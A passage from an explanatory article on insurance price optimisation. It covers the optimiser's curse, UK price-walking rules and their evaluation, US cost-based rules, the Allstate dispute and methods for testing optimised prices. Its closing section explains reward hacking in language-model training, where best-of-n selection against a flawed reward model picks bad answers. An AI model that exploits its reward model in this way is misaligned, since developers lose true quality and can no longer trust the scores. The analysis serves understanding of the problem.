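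The optimiser chooses the full 10%. A year later it starts from £1,100, which the model now treats as the price customers are used to. Another 10% increase again loses only about a quarter of them, so the optimiser makes the same choice every year.

| Renewal | Price | Customers left | Profit | Profit if the price had stayed at £1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | £1,100 | 75 | £18,700 | £12,000 |
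| Third | £1,331 | 42 | £20,100 | £7,700 |
| Fifth | £1,611 | 23 | £17,800 | £4,900 |

After five renewals, the remaining customers pay 61% more for the same risk. Without the 10% limit, the best increase would be 49% in the first year and would never fall below about 16%. The model could be accurate for customers who compare a renewal quote only with last year's bill, but anyone who checks the market would eventually leave.

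An insurer that plans further ahead would be more careful with early price increases, but it would also have a reason to discount the first year. The five renewals in the example bring in about £960 for each customer the insurer starts with, so it can afford to sell the first policy below cost, even though a lower starting price also lowers the later ones. Rivals can make the same calculation, so competition pushes down the price for new customers.

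How long a customer has stayed, known as tenure, also becomes a good predictor of price sensitivity. Suppose half of an insurer's new customers never compare prices, and 95% of them renew each year. The other half compare every year, and only 50% of them renew. After three renewals, most of the customers who compare have left and 87% of those remaining never compare, so the insurer can rely on tenure without knowing which customers are loyal.

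### What the UK regulator found

Most of the firms in the FCA's sample gradually raised prices for customers who kept renewing, a practice called price walking. The FCA's 2020 final report compares the average prices that new and long-standing customers paid for a typical risk.

| Type of insurance | New customer | Customer for more than five years | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | £285 | £370 | 30% |
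| Buildings | £130 | £238 | 83% |
| Buildings and contents | £165 | £287 | 74% |
| Contents | £56 | £138 | 146% |

Customers who had stayed for five years or more held 10 million policies. The regulator also estimated that 6 million policyholders paid high prices in 2018, and that they would have saved £1.2bn, about £200 each, if they had paid the average for their risk. The two groups overlap only partly, because the FCA's interim report found that some people who had been with their insurer for less than four years also paid high prices.

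Insurers used between about 50 and more than 400 facts about each customer in their pricing models. To set the margin, some looked at where people shopped, which web browser they used and what time of day they bought the policy. But price walking didn't always depend on detailed data. Insurers often knew little about customers on policies no longer sold to new customers, and some may have given them all the same increase each year.

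According to the FCA, insurers as a whole did not make excessive profits from this. They typically lost money on some new customers in the first year. Insurers, intermediaries and price comparison websites also spent about £2.4bn a year on attracting business, and in home insurance these costs were 29% of premiums. At least part of what loyal customers overpaid therefore went on winning other customers. Each insurer could gain by raising its prices at each renewal, but competition removed much of the gain for the industry.

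### Tying the renewal price to the new customer's price

The FCA's *General insurance pricing practices market study* (2021) sets out the rule that took effect on 1 January 2022. When an insurer offers to renew a home or motor policy, the price may not exceed what it would charge an equivalent new customer through the same sales channel. The rule also covers insurers in Gibraltar, which sell at least a fifth of UK motor insurance.

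The rule adds a constraint to the optimisation. Suppose a £10 increase would earn an insurer an extra £8,000 from its renewing customers. Before 2022, it could have raised only their price, but now it must also charge new customers £10 more. If this brings in £4,000 from those who still buy but loses 100 sales, each worth £150 in present and future profit, the increase costs the insurer £3,000 overall, so competition for new customers also holds down the price for people who never shop around.

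The FCA considered limiting the margin on each customer instead, but insurers could still have walked prices up to the limit, and some people might have been unable to get insurance. It also considered making insurers reset the price after a fixed number of renewals, but that would have allowed price walking in the years before each reset.

An insurer needs to work out what it would charge a long-standing customer if she were new, but it may lack some of the information it asks new customers for. The FCA lets insurers choose how to fill these gaps, provided the result doesn't systematically penalise customers for having stayed longer. If an insurer has learned that a customer is a lower risk than it thought, for example from a device that monitors her driving, it must take this into account.

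The comparison applies on the day the insurer prepares the renewal notice, so a customer could still find a cheaper quote from her own insurer if it cuts its prices the following week. Respondents to the consultation also warned that insurers could recreate price walking by giving new customers vouchers or temporary discounts, so the regulator wrote more detailed rules on incentives.

### Home insurance after the rule

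Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) examined the rule's effects in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*. They are economists at the FCA, so the regulator was assessing its own rule, although an outside academic reviewed the work. They collected data on roughly a tenth of the customers of 16 home insurers and 13 motor insurers, covering 2019 to early 2024.

| Average price | 2019–2021 | 2022 to early 2024 |
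|---|---|---|
| Home, new customers | £176.64 | £222.36 |
| Home, existing customers | £272.02 | £271.53 |
| Motor, new customers | £458.24 | £569.38 |
| Motor, existing customers | £437.48 | £460.19 |

In home insurance, the gap between existing and new customers' premiums fell from £95.38 to £49.17. Existing customers paid almost the same as before, so nearly all of the narrowing came from higher prices for new customers. Inflation was high during this period, so existing customers' premiums fell in real terms. But a reader who saw only the smaller gap might wrongly assume that their bills had fallen by £46.

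The remaining £49 may be consistent with the rule. When supervisors investigated firms whose margins still rose with tenure, they generally found technical errors or an acceptable explanation. One such explanation is that price-sensitive customers leave sooner, while those who chose a less competitive policy for reasons other than price tend to stay and make up a larger share of long-standing customers. The rule allows an insurer to charge them a higher margin if it would also have done so when they were new.

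### Why motor insurance looks different

In motor insurance, it was new customers who paid more, and the gap grew from £20.76 before the rule to £109.19 after it. Chan and colleagues count this as a success, because renewing drivers cost much less to insure on average. They have typically been driving for longer, and the insurer knows more about them.

Suppose an insurer expects claims of £400 from a new driver and £300 from a long-standing one, and charges both £450. The prices are equal, but the margins are £50 and £150. If the insurer instead took a margin of £75 on each, the new driver would pay £475 and the long-standing one £375. The prices would then differ by £100 because the insurer had stopped taking a larger margin from the long-standing customer.

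This also explains how the same regulator could report that long-standing motor customers paid £85 more than new ones. The £85 is the difference between drivers of the same risk, whereas the averages in the later study include all drivers.

Expected margins rose much less with tenure after 2022 than before. This is better evidence that price walking declined than a wider gap alone, which could also have appeared if claims costs had risen faster for new drivers. The margin comparison is still imperfect, because several insurers changed how they estimated claims during the study, and the earlier period included the Covid lockdowns, when people drove less.

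### Did average prices fall?

Narrowing the price gap between customers and lowering the average price are separate aims. To test whether the rule lowered the average price, Chan and colleagues needed to estimate what prices would have been without it. The rule applied to every insurer, so they could not use unaffected insurers as a comparison.

They instead divided policies into groups with the same underwriter, intermediary, sales channel and type of cover. For each group, they measured how much margins before 2022 rose with each extra year of tenure. They then compared price changes between groups with a lot of price walking and groups with little. If the rule lowered prices, it should have lowered them more in the groups with more price walking.

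In motor insurance, they estimated that the rule lowered prices by an average of £6.63 per policy. That is about 1.3% of the average premium after the change, or £186m a year across the 28 million motor policies written in 2024. Their central estimate of the benefit over ten years is about £1.6bn, with a range of £163m to £3.0bn. This range includes the regulator's original forecast of £2.5bn, but its lower end is less than a tenth of that forecast.

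They found no statistically significant effect on home insurance prices, where the forecast had implied savings of about £1.7bn. The effect may have been too small to detect among the other changes in the market, so this result doesn't show that the rule failed. But the central estimates support less than half of the forecast £4.2bn.

The method can also miss an effect that is the same across all groups. If the rule made every insurer compete a little less hard for new customers, prices could rise by the same amount in groups with and without a history of price walking, and comparing the groups would not show the rise. The £6.63 is therefore better evidence of how the rule changed the prices it affected most than of its effect on the whole market.

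Insurers might also have made up for lost income by offering worse cover, but the evidence was mixed. Cover limits rose and average claim payments stayed stable, but motor customers had to pay more of each claim themselves. Complying initially cost smaller insurers an average of £5.0m, against a forecast of £2.2m. Firms reported these costs voluntarily, so those with high costs may have been more likely to respond.

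### American rules based on cost

Almost all American states prohibit insurance rates that are "excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory". Under the NAIC's model laws, which states can choose to adopt, a price difference is unfair if it doesn't equitably reflect differences in expected losses and expenses. This test compares a customer's price with the cost of insuring her, whereas the UK rule compares an existing customer's price with what the insurer would charge a new customer. In principle, the American test therefore also protects a new customer who pays more because a model predicts that she won't shop around.

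In its 2015 white paper, the NAIC concluded that four practices were inconsistent with this standard:

- setting prices by a customer's price elasticity
- setting them by how likely a customer is to shop around
- adjusting them for retention at the level of the individual
- setting them by how likely a customer is to ask questions or complain

The paper also recommended that two customers with the same risk profile pay the same premium for the same cover, apart from temporary differences while an insurer phases in a change. This gives customers limited protection because the paper defines a risk profile as the characteristics listed in the insurer's own rating plan. An insurer could choose those characteristics partly by price sensitivity, apply them to everyone, and still charge the same price to people with the same profile. To detect this, a regulator has to compare each characteristic's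 effect on the premium with its effect on the insurer's costs.

That comparison is hard to make without the insurer's help. In a 2013 survey by Earnix, a company that sells optimisation software, 45% of large North American insurers reported using some form of price optimisation. Yet state regulators told the NAIC that few of the rate plans they received mentioned it. The white paper therefore suggested requiring insurers to disclose any use of demand models, the cost-based figure for each rating factor, and the reason for any difference between that figure and the one they chose.

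Maryland was the first state to act explicitly against price optimisation, in October 2014. The Markup's *Newly Public Documents Allege Allstate Overcharged Loyal California Customers $1 billion* (2022) reports that 18 states and Washington, D.C., had declared it illegal. The restrictions vary. California defined the practice as any method of taking account of people's willingness to pay more than others, and prohibited all of it. *Still no consensus on price optimization in Calif*, a commentary by the law firm Carlton Fields, describes later statements by other states as more cautious, raising concerns without banning any particular practice.

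New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, in force since November 2025, requires businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. It does not limit the price, and it exempts companies regulated under the state's insurance law. The FCA had considered making insurers explain price increases in renewal notices, but doubted that this would have enough effect to be worthwhile. An explanation would not help customers who don't read their renewal notices.

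The European Union's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, took a position between the British and American ones. In a March 2023 statement, it said that insurers breach their duty to treat customers fairly when they repeatedly raise prices at renewal for reasons unrelated to risk or cost. It did not object to all price differences between customers of equal risk. The statement only guides national supervisors in applying existing law.

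### The Allstate dispute

The case of Allstate, a large American car insurer, shows how hard it can be to establish whether a price reflects cost or willingness to pay. Allstate proposed a new rating factor in Maryland. The Markup analysed the details Allstate had given the regulator and found that, under the plan, the insurer would have charged more to customers who already paid high premiums and severely limited their discounts. Maryland rejected the plan over concerns about price optimisation. The journalists found similar algorithms in ten other states but did not have the data to tell whether those algorithms worked the same way.

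The California dispute concerned ordinary rating factors. A customer sued Allstate in 2015, and a federal court referred the question to the state's insurance commissioner. Edward Cimini, an actuary at the state insurance department, testified that Allstate gave smaller discounts to people who had been driving for over 39 years, and that costs did not justify this. He thought these drivers were unlikely to shop around. Allan Schwartz, a consultant hired by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, estimated that Allstate had overcharged Californian drivers by about $1bn over a decade.

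Allstate denied ever using price optimisation in California and pointed out that the department had reviewed and approved its plan in 2011 without raising these concerns. The dispute was about whether the discount was as large as the drivers' lower costs justified. A rule requiring equal prices for equal profiles would not have settled it, because all drivers with the same experience got the same discount.

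A federal court approved a $25m settlement in May 2024, according to Tycko & Zavareei, the law firm that represented the customers (*Federal Court Approves $25 Million Class Action Settlement Regarding Allstate Auto Insurance*, 2024). The firm's case summary, *$25 Million Class Action Settlement Regarding Allstate Auto Insurance Pricing*, reports that the settlement covered more than 1.2 million customers and that Allstate agreed to file a new rating plan without price optimisation. The settlement comes to about $21 per customer before legal fees, or 2.5% of the alleged overcharge. Because the parties settled, the court did not decide whether Allstate had used price optimisation or whether the $1bn estimate was right.

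### Who pays for the low prices

Price walking transfers money from people who stay to people who switch. Whether this is unfair depends partly on who is in each group. The clearest difference in the British data is age. According to the FCA, motor customers under 45 had been with their insurer for less than two years on average, and those aged 65 or over for more than four. High-margin customers also knew less about how insurers set prices.

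The evidence that these customers are more likely to be vulnerable is weaker. The FCA's interim report found that one in three people who paid high prices had at least one characteristic of vulnerability, such as low financial resilience, but we can't tell whether that is unusual without the share among everyone else. The FCA's final report found that no such characteristic was consistently more common among high-margin customers. In home insurance, though, there was some evidence that vulnerable people paid more relative to their risk, and people with incomes below £30,000 paid higher margins on combined policies.

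A model can produce these differences without data on income or vulnerability, because shopping habits and credit history can act as proxies for them. A few insurers told the FCA that they had changed or dropped factors after finding that these correlated with potential vulnerability. Others stopped optimising prices for customers above a certain age.

American survey results conflict on whether poorer people shop around less. The NAIC paper cites an industry poll in which 68% of people with incomes under $35,000 had compared prices when they last bought car insurance, against 61% of those with incomes over $100,000. In another industry study, 21% of households with incomes under $20,000 had shopped around in the past year, against 26% of those with $100,000 or more. The second study's question matters more for price walking, because someone who compared prices ten years ago and never again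 would count as a shopper only in the first.

Price walking also forces customers who do switch to search every year to avoid an increase, and insurers must keep paying to replace those who leave. Chan and colleagues report that the regulator forecast its rule would reduce this switching, saving firms between £513m and £594m and saving customers time worth between £299m and £345m. They could not put a value on what customers actually saved.

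But some people benefit from the low prices that loyal customers subsidise. Respondents told the FCA that young drivers and people on low incomes who shop around would pay more under its rule. The regulator accepted that some would, but argued that the lowest prices were unsustainable and that regular switchers didn't always get them. The £46 rise in the average price for new home customers is consistent with the respondents' warning, though inflation also contributed.

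The FCA also considered banning insurers from predicting whether a customer would renew or negotiate. It decided against this because some price optimisation strengthens competition. If a customer prefers a rival's brand, an insurer can offer her a lower price to win her over, and the rival may have to respond. But if a customer doesn't realise that her renewal price is high, no other insurer gets the chance to compete for her. The regulator expected a complete ban to leave consumers worse off overall, so it prohibited higher prices based on tenure and left other price optimisation legal.

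Suppose one customer knows that a rival is £50 cheaper but stays because she likes how her insurer handles claims, while another stays because he has never compared prices. A demand model can't easily tell them apart. Both renew after a price increase, so their records look the same, and the model gives them the same low price sensitivity. An insurer that maximises profit will therefore charge both more. The UK rule still allows this, as long as the insurer would charge a similar new customer the same price.

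## Testing an optimised price and limiting the damage

An insurer that has used a demand model to choose its prices should not rely on the same model to estimate what those prices will earn, because the optimiser has exploited the model's errors. Miller and Moulder list this as the first lesson from their simulations and mention two independent checks. The insurer can reuse records from customers who received random prices, or keep some customers on unoptimised prices and compare the results.

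### Valuing new prices with an old price test

Off-policy evaluation uses data collected under one pricing rule to estimate what a new rule would earn. The basic method is inverse propensity weighting, where the propensity is the probability that a customer received a particular price.

Suppose an insurer quotes 300 people £400, £450 or £500, choosing each price at random with equal probability. Half of them are under 40. Everyone has a risk cost of £350, so a sale earns £50, £100 or £150. By chance, exactly 50 people in each age group get each price.

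| Buyers out of 50 | £400 | £450 | £500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 35 | 20 | 8 |
| 40 and over | 40 | 34 | 25 |

The insurer wants to know what it would earn by charging £450 to people under 40 and £500 to everyone else. It has never used this rule, but 100 of the 300 people happened to get the price the rule would have given them. The calculation uses only those 100:

1. The 50 younger people quoted £450 bought 20 policies, which earned £2,000.
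2. The 50 older people quoted £500 bought 25 policies, which earned £3,750.
3. Each of these people had a one-in-three chance of getting that price, so each counts three times. The total of £5,750 becomes £17,250.
4. Dividing by all 300 people gives £57.50 per person.

The insurer can value other rules with the same records. Charging everyone £450, for example, would earn an estimated £54 per person. In general,

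estimated profit per customer = (1/n) × Σ (profit from customer i × mᵢ ÷ qᵢ)

where n is the number of customers in the test, mᵢ is 1 if customer i received the price the new rule would charge and 0 otherwise, and qᵢ is the probability that the test gave her that price.

The estimate is right on average because the two uses of q cancel out. Suppose a customer would earn the insurer £75 on average at the new rule's price. She has a one-in-three chance of receiving that price in the test. If she does, she counts as £225 on average, and otherwise she counts as zero, so her average contribution is a third of £225, or £75. The estimate doesn't depend on any assumption about how demand varies with price, so a badly shaped demand curve can't bias it.

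It does take the risk cost as given. If the insurer has underestimated claims, the estimate will be too high for every rule that sells to those customers. Günther and colleagues point out that an insurer could use actual claims instead, but a few large claims would then make the results much noisier.

Even without claims, the method is noisy because it discards so many records. The £57.50 estimate has a margin of error of about £16. If the insurer had charged all 300 people the new prices, the margin would have been about £7. The new rule's lead over charging everyone £450 is £3.50, with a margin of about £19, so this test can't show which is better. A test with more prices would leave fewer matching records for each rule.

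The insurer can reduce the noise by using its demand model, without assuming the model is accurate. It starts with the model's profit forecast for the new rule, then uses the matching records to estimate how wrong that forecast is. If the model forecasts £65 per person and the weighted records show an average shortfall of £7.50, the corrected estimate is £57.50. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, describe this approach, which statisticians call doubly robust estimation. If the test probabilities are known, an inaccurate model doesn't bias the estimate. A perfectly accurate model would cut the margin of error in this example from £16 to about £12.

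Reweighting cannot estimate the profit from a price that the insurer never tried. If the new rule charged older people £550, none of their records would match, and the formula would put the profit from them at zero. A demand model would give a more plausible figure, but there would be no evidence to support it. Guelman recommends that insurers at least plot which kinds of customer received which price changes, so that they can see such gaps before optimising.

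### Using records from nearby prices

Ignoring two-thirds of the records seems wasteful, because a customer's response to £450 is also evidence about demand at £460. Günther and colleagues propose a version of inverse propensity weighting that also uses responses to nearby prices. They illustrate it with three similar customers, each offered a random discount of 10%, 20% or 30% on a price of 100. The first pays 90, the second refuses, and the third pays 70.

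Plain weighting values the three discounts at 90, 0 and 70, although it is hard to believe that only the middle discount would sell nothing. The new method assumes that, for customers of a given kind, expected revenue changes with the discount along a simple curve, here a straight line. To value the 10% discount, it counts the first customer 2.5 times, the second once and the third minus half a time:

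(2.5 × 90 + 1 × 0 − 0.5 × 70) ÷ 3 = 63

The values for the other two discounts are 53 and 43, which lie on the straight line that best fits the plain estimates. The insurer still doesn't have to assume anything about how age or other characteristics affect demand, but the estimates will be biased if profit doesn't follow the chosen curve as the price changes.

Günther and colleagues tested the method on simulated customers buying travel insurance with an airline ticket. The insurer's expected claims were 10% of the ticket price, and it normally added 5% to this for profit. In the price test, it randomly left this profit loading unchanged or raised or lowered it by 10% or 20%. The smoothed estimates were about as accurate as plain weighted estimates from twice as many records. A conventional demand model's estimates barely improved after about 50,000 records, because it left out the traveller's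 destination and some combinations of characteristics that affected demand.

The simulation suited the new method in some ways. The researchers smoothed with a quadratic curve, knowing that their simulated profits followed one closely. The range of premiums was also very narrow, since raising a 5% loading by a fifth adds only about 1% to the premium. To make such a small increase affect sales, they made some customers so price-sensitive that it cut their chance of buying by 80%. When they used the method to value loadings up to 30% above or below normal, the estimates stayed accurate slightly outside the tested range, but the errors grew further out. An insurer testing price changes of 20% would have more reason to worry about the shape of the curve.

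### Choosing a rule with some records and judging it with others

An insurer can value any number of rules with one price test, so it can easily repeat the optimiser's curse by picking the rule with the highest estimate. In the 300-person example, nine rules are possible if the price depends only on age group, and the one valued at £57.50 has the highest estimate. If the insurer chose it for that reason, £57.50 is probably an overestimate, even though the method is unbiased for any rule chosen in advance.

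Sample splitting works better here than in the earlier profit cliff example. The insurer estimates the chosen rule's value from a weighted count of real purchases in the second part of the records, not from another fitted model, so the estimate doesn't repeat the demand model's mistakes.

The second part of the data must not influence the choice either. In their simulation, Günther and colleagues trained five neural networks on each dataset and kept the one with the highest estimated profit on held-out records. This is a sensible way to choose a network, but its estimated profit will be slightly too high because it is the highest of five estimates. An insurer that chose this way would need a third set of records for its final estimate.

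The researchers compared three pricing methods, each trained on 20 simulated datasets of a million customers. One was predict-then-optimise with a logistic demand model. The other two, a neural network and a simpler linear method, learned prices from the weighted records. Because the researchers had designed the simulated customers, they could calculate the true expected profit of every pricing rule.

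All three came close to the best possible profit. The neural network came closest, but its advantage almost disappeared when the researchers removed the complicated combinations of characteristics from the simulation. The logistic model overestimated the profit from its own prices in both versions of the simulation, while the weighted estimates had little error. The simulation is therefore better evidence for changing how insurers check their prices than for changing how they choose them, especially since few insurers will have a million randomly priced quotes to train a neural network on.

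### A live test of personalised prices

A company can also test a new rule by using it. Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, did this with ZipRecruiter, a recruitment website that was charging small employers a monthly subscription of $99. In the first experiment, in 2015, the company quoted each of 7,867 prospective customers one of ten prices at random, between $19 and $399. Raising the price from $99 to $199 reduced the number of buyers by only a quarter.

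The researchers fitted a logistic demand model to the results, using what employers had said about themselves and their vacancies when they registered. Under the model, the best single price was $327, and the best prices for individual employers ranged from $126 to $6,292. ZipRecruiter then ran a second experiment on about 5,300 new prospective customers. It charged some of them $99, some $249, and the rest a personalised price of up to $499.

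| Prices in the second experiment | Forecast revenue per prospective customer | Actual revenue | 95% interval for actual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $99 | $25.50 | $22.57 | $20.36 to $24.77 |
| $249 | $38.37 | $37.79 | $33.15 to $42.42 |
| Personalised, up to $499 | $41.05 | $41.59 | $37.49 to $45.70 |

An extra customer costs ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so revenue is nearly the same as profit. The forecast for personalised prices was almost exactly right, with no sign of the optimiser's curse, although the interval is consistent with a forecast up to about 9% too high. The largest error was at $99, the one price nobody had optimised. Demand had perhaps changed since the first experiment.

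Raising everyone's price to $249 increased revenue by 67%, and personalising prices added another 10%. Dubé and Misra estimated an 87% probability that personalised prices were more profitable than a uniform $249. These results support Miller and Moulder's advice to work on the overall price level before optimising individual prices.

The model probably did well because it was trained on random prices and tested within two months, on similar customers and mostly at prices near those in the first experiment. Insurers face a harder problem, since their costs differ between customers and a low quote can attract people whose claims they have underestimated. The second experiment measured only the first month's revenue. When the researchers allowed for future subscriptions, using a simple assumption about renewals, the best single price fell from $327 to $261.

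Whether customers gained depends on what they would otherwise have paid. Every personalised price was higher than the original $99, at least before rounding. Under the model's uncapped prices, 63% of employers would have paid less than if everyone had been charged $327. But those who paid more would have lost so much that total consumer surplus, the value customers get beyond what they pay, would have fallen by 25%. With the $499 limit, it would have fallen by only 2%. Personalised prices with the limit would have reduced it by 11% compared with the $249 that ZipRecruiter adopted. These effects are estimates from the demand model, which has to infer how much more each employer would have been willing to pay, and the experiment didn't measure them directly.

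### Limiting price changes

ZipRecruiter's managers set the $499 limit partly because they didn't want to go too far beyond the tested prices, and partly because they thought higher prices would damage goodwill. A cap like this guards against errors in the demand curve at prices where the company has little or no data.

The model forecast that the cap would reduce revenue per prospective customer from $46.57 to $42.21. That loss is more than half of the gain from personalising prices instead of charging everyone $327. But about a quarter of the recommended prices were above $399, the highest price in the first experiment. Most of the forecast loss therefore comes from prices that no customer had seen, and the true loss could be much smaller.

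For the £1,000 insurance customer with an estimated price sensitivity of −3, limiting the increase to 20% gives up £67 of expected profit if the estimate is right, but saves £44 if her true sensitivity is −5. On profit alone, the cap is worth having only if the insurer thinks there is at least a 60% chance that her true sensitivity is −5. An insurer with good evidence could reasonably allow larger changes, and Miller and Moulder suggest that it may want its price test to cover the whole range of changes the optimiser might use.

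A cap on price changes doesn't prevent errors within the permitted range. Miller and Moulder simulated an insurer that never changed a price by more than 20%, but when its estimates of price sensitivity were poor enough, it still did worse than if it had not optimised. A cap on each year's increase also allows large increases over time, as in the price-walking example. To prevent this, the insurer needs to limit the price relative to something that doesn't rise with last year's price, such as the risk cost or, as British law now requires, the price for an equivalent new customer.

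### Shrinking uncertain estimates

Shrinkage addresses the noise in estimates for individual customers. An unusually low estimate of price sensitivity is more likely to be too low than too high, so the insurer moves it towards the average before optimising:

adjusted estimate = average + w × (estimate − average)

w = variance of true sensitivities ÷ (variance of true sensitivities + variance of errors)

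Suppose sensitivity averages −3, and the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, so w is one half. A customer with an estimate of −1.5 then gets an adjusted estimate of −2.25. If the errors and true values follow bell curves, this is the average true sensitivity of customers with an estimate of −1.5. If she otherwise resembles the £1,000 customer, her best price falls from about £2,060 to £1,680. Smith and Winkler recommended the same kind of correction for the optimiser's curse. In the example of ten pricing rules that all earn £2m, the true values don't vary, so w is zero and every forecast becomes £2m.

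The drawback is that customers who really are unusual now get prices too close to those of an average customer. The extreme case is giving everyone the average sensitivity, which cost the insurer in Miller and Moulder's simulation about 60% of the possible gain from optimisation.

Dubé and Misra needed shrinkage because they had to estimate 266 coefficients, apart from the basic ones, from fewer than 8,000 customers. They used the lasso, a method that penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to zero. They repeated the estimation 100 times, giving customers different random weights each time, and the resulting models used between 58 and 188 of the possible inputs. They chose each price by its average profit across all 100 models, so that no single model's errors determined it.

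On customers held back from training, the lasso correctly predicted 76.9% of purchase decisions, against 70.3% for a model without shrinkage. The lasso did no better than predicting that nobody would buy, because only about 23% of people in the first experiment bought.

Shrinkage can't correct an error that all the estimates share. If training on previously optimised prices has made the average estimated price sensitivity too low, shrinkage moves every customer's estimate towards that low average. It also can't correct a demand curve of the wrong shape, and it can create false gains, as in the loyalty-score example.

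### Preparing for the worst plausible case

An insurer can also choose the price that does best under the least favourable demand curve it considers plausible. Suppose it thinks the £1,000 customer's sensitivity could be either −3 or −5. For any price increase, −5 is the worse case because more customers like her would leave. The insurer therefore charges £1,264, the best price for −5. If her sensitivity is −3, the insurer gives up £40 of expected profit. If it is −5, the insurer avoids the £50 loss from charging £1,490.

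For a price cut, the worse case is a sensitivity of −3, because the lower price would persuade fewer customers to stay. This method therefore keeps prices closer to last year's in both directions, especially for customers the insurer knows less about, whereas a cap treats all customers alike. If the insurer thinks the two sensitivities are equally likely and wants the highest average profit, it should charge about £1,360. Protecting against the worst case lowers the price by about £96, to £1,264.

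An insurer can compare whole pricing rules by their lower confidence bounds, the bottom of each rule's range of plausible profits. Dubé and Misra published such ranges for their forecasts from the first experiment, though they didn't choose prices this way.

| Pricing rule | Forecast revenue per prospective customer | Bottom of 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays $99 | $25.09 | $23.02 |
| Everyone pays $327 | $39.01 | $31.90 |
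| Personalised, no cap | $46.57 | $32.89 |
| Personalised, up to $499 | $42.21 | $33.41 |

Personalised prices without a cap have the highest forecast revenue, but the capped version has the highest lower bound. A cautious firm would choose the cap and give up $4.36 of forecast revenue per prospective customer. The forecast and its range come from the same logistic model, so the lower bound accounts for uncertainty about the curve's coefficients but not about its shape. If the firm compares hundreds of rules by their lower bounds, the highest bound will tend to be too high.

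Bastani and colleagues take a different cautious approach, looking for rules whose improvement a later test is likely to confirm. Their method weighs the expected gain against the z-score, which is the estimated gain divided by its standard error. By the usual standard, a gain is statistically significant if its z-score is at least 1.96.

Suppose an insurer tosses a coin to decide whether to quote £400 or £500 to each of 100 people, split into two groups of 50. Each person has a risk cost of £350. In both groups, 80% of people would buy at £400. At £500, 60% of the first group would buy but only 30% of the second. The higher price raises the expected profit per person from £40 to £90 in the first group, but only from £40 to £45 in the second.

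| New rule | Expected gain per person over the coin toss | Chance that the test shows a significant gain |
|---|---|---|
| Charge everyone £500 | £13.75 | 44% |
| Charge the first group £500, and the second group £500 with a probability of 58% | £12.70 | 56% |

The second group adds little to the gain but a lot of noise. Keeping its prices close to the original coin toss makes the improvement easier to prove, at a cost of about £1 per person. Bastani and colleagues show that, in general, the rule with the highest expected z-score makes small changes to the tested prices, and larger ones only where the expected gain is large compared with the noise. If the insurer raises its expected gain beyond what this rule achieves, the gain becomes harder to prove.

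Before spending months on optimisation, an insurer could use the method to find out whether a price test is large enough to prove that any new rule is better. But the method chooses the rule using a model's estimates of profit and noise, so it can still choose badly, although the later test would probably expose the mistake. It also requires the insurer to keep setting some prices at random, so two identical customers could pay different amounts, which would be hard to explain to them.

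### Keeping some customers on unoptimised prices

A permanent control group is a random sample of customers whose prices the insurer never optimises. Comparing this group with the customers whose prices are optimised can reveal the combined effect of noise, misspecification and outdated data, because the comparison doesn't depend on a demand model. Miller and Moulder regard this kind of validation as the main protection against misjudged price sensitivity.

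Suppose an insurer has 100,000 customers like the £1,000 customer, and optimisation raises profit by 19%, or about £23 per customer. If the insurer keeps 5% of them as a control group, it gives up that gain on 5,000 people, which costs about £114,000 a year, or slightly less than 1% of profit. If optimisation actually lowers profit, the insurer earns more per customer from the control group than from the others.

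If the insurer calculates profit using expected claims, the comparison is precise to within about £2 per customer in the first year, but it misses any errors in the risk cost. If the insurer uses actual claims, and each customer has a 25% chance of a £3,400 claim, the margin of error rises to about £37. The insurer would then need about three years of results to bring the margin below the £23 gain. It can reasonably use both figures, the first for an early answer and the second to check for underpriced risks.

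If optimisation raises the average premium, the insurer may earn more from the optimised group simply because those customers pay more. The insurer should therefore change the control group's prices by a uniform percentage that keeps the same share of risk volume as the optimised prices do. It also needs to follow the same customers for several years, because the advantage of optimised prices tends to shrink as the less price-sensitive customers leave.

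A control group shows whether optimisation is working but not how to improve it, because it compares only two sets of prices and both could be far from the best. A total gain can also hide losses on particular groups of customers. The insurer still needs a random price test to find better prices. Control groups and random price tests may both be impossible in the many American states where an insurer must offer the same price to everyone in the same rating class.

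Comparing customers given optimised prices with a control group also can't detect an effect that reaches both groups. If optimisation leads an insurer to raise most of its prices and its rivals follow, customers in the control group will find fewer cheap alternatives and become less likely to leave. Profit then rises in both groups, and the comparison doesn't show that the whole market has become more expensive.

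## The same failure when AI systems are trained against a learned score

Developers of language models also fit a model and then optimise against it, but they can check the result less easily than an insurer can check its prices against the profit they earn. They want a language model to give answers that people judge to be good, but it produces too many answers during training for people to judge them all. They therefore train a second network, called a reward model, to predict people's judgements, and adjust the language model until its answers score highly.

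To train the reward model, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The network gives each answer a score, and training adjusts the scores to fit those choices:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

This is the logistic curve that insurers use for demand. If A scores one point higher than B, the model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time.

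| Pricing | Training a language model |
|---|---|
| The price | The answer |
| Records of who bought or renewed | People's choices between answers |
| Modelled profit | The reward model's score |
| Realised profit | Human judgement of the answer |
| A limit on price changes | A limit on drift from the starting model |

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe this training as a decision made under a misspecified objective. They add that the decision affects the size of the error, because optimisation changes which answers the reward model has to score. A pricing optimiser also changes what its model has to predict when it moves prices outside the range an insurer has tested.

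### How a good score picks a bad answer

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a question. The language model gives a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 1, their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model correctly ranks the good answer above the mediocre one, but it gives the bad answer the highest score because of an irrelevant feature.

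This reward model would look accurate in an ordinary test, where it would correctly rank about 92% of pairs of different answers drawn from the language model. But suppose the developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n.

| Answers generated | Chance of keeping the bad answer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
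| 10 | 18% | 0.81 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.47 |

Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a small sample helps, because it usually replaces a mediocre answer with a good one. A larger sample almost always includes a rare bad answer that scores highest and is chosen. The average score rises with each row of the table.

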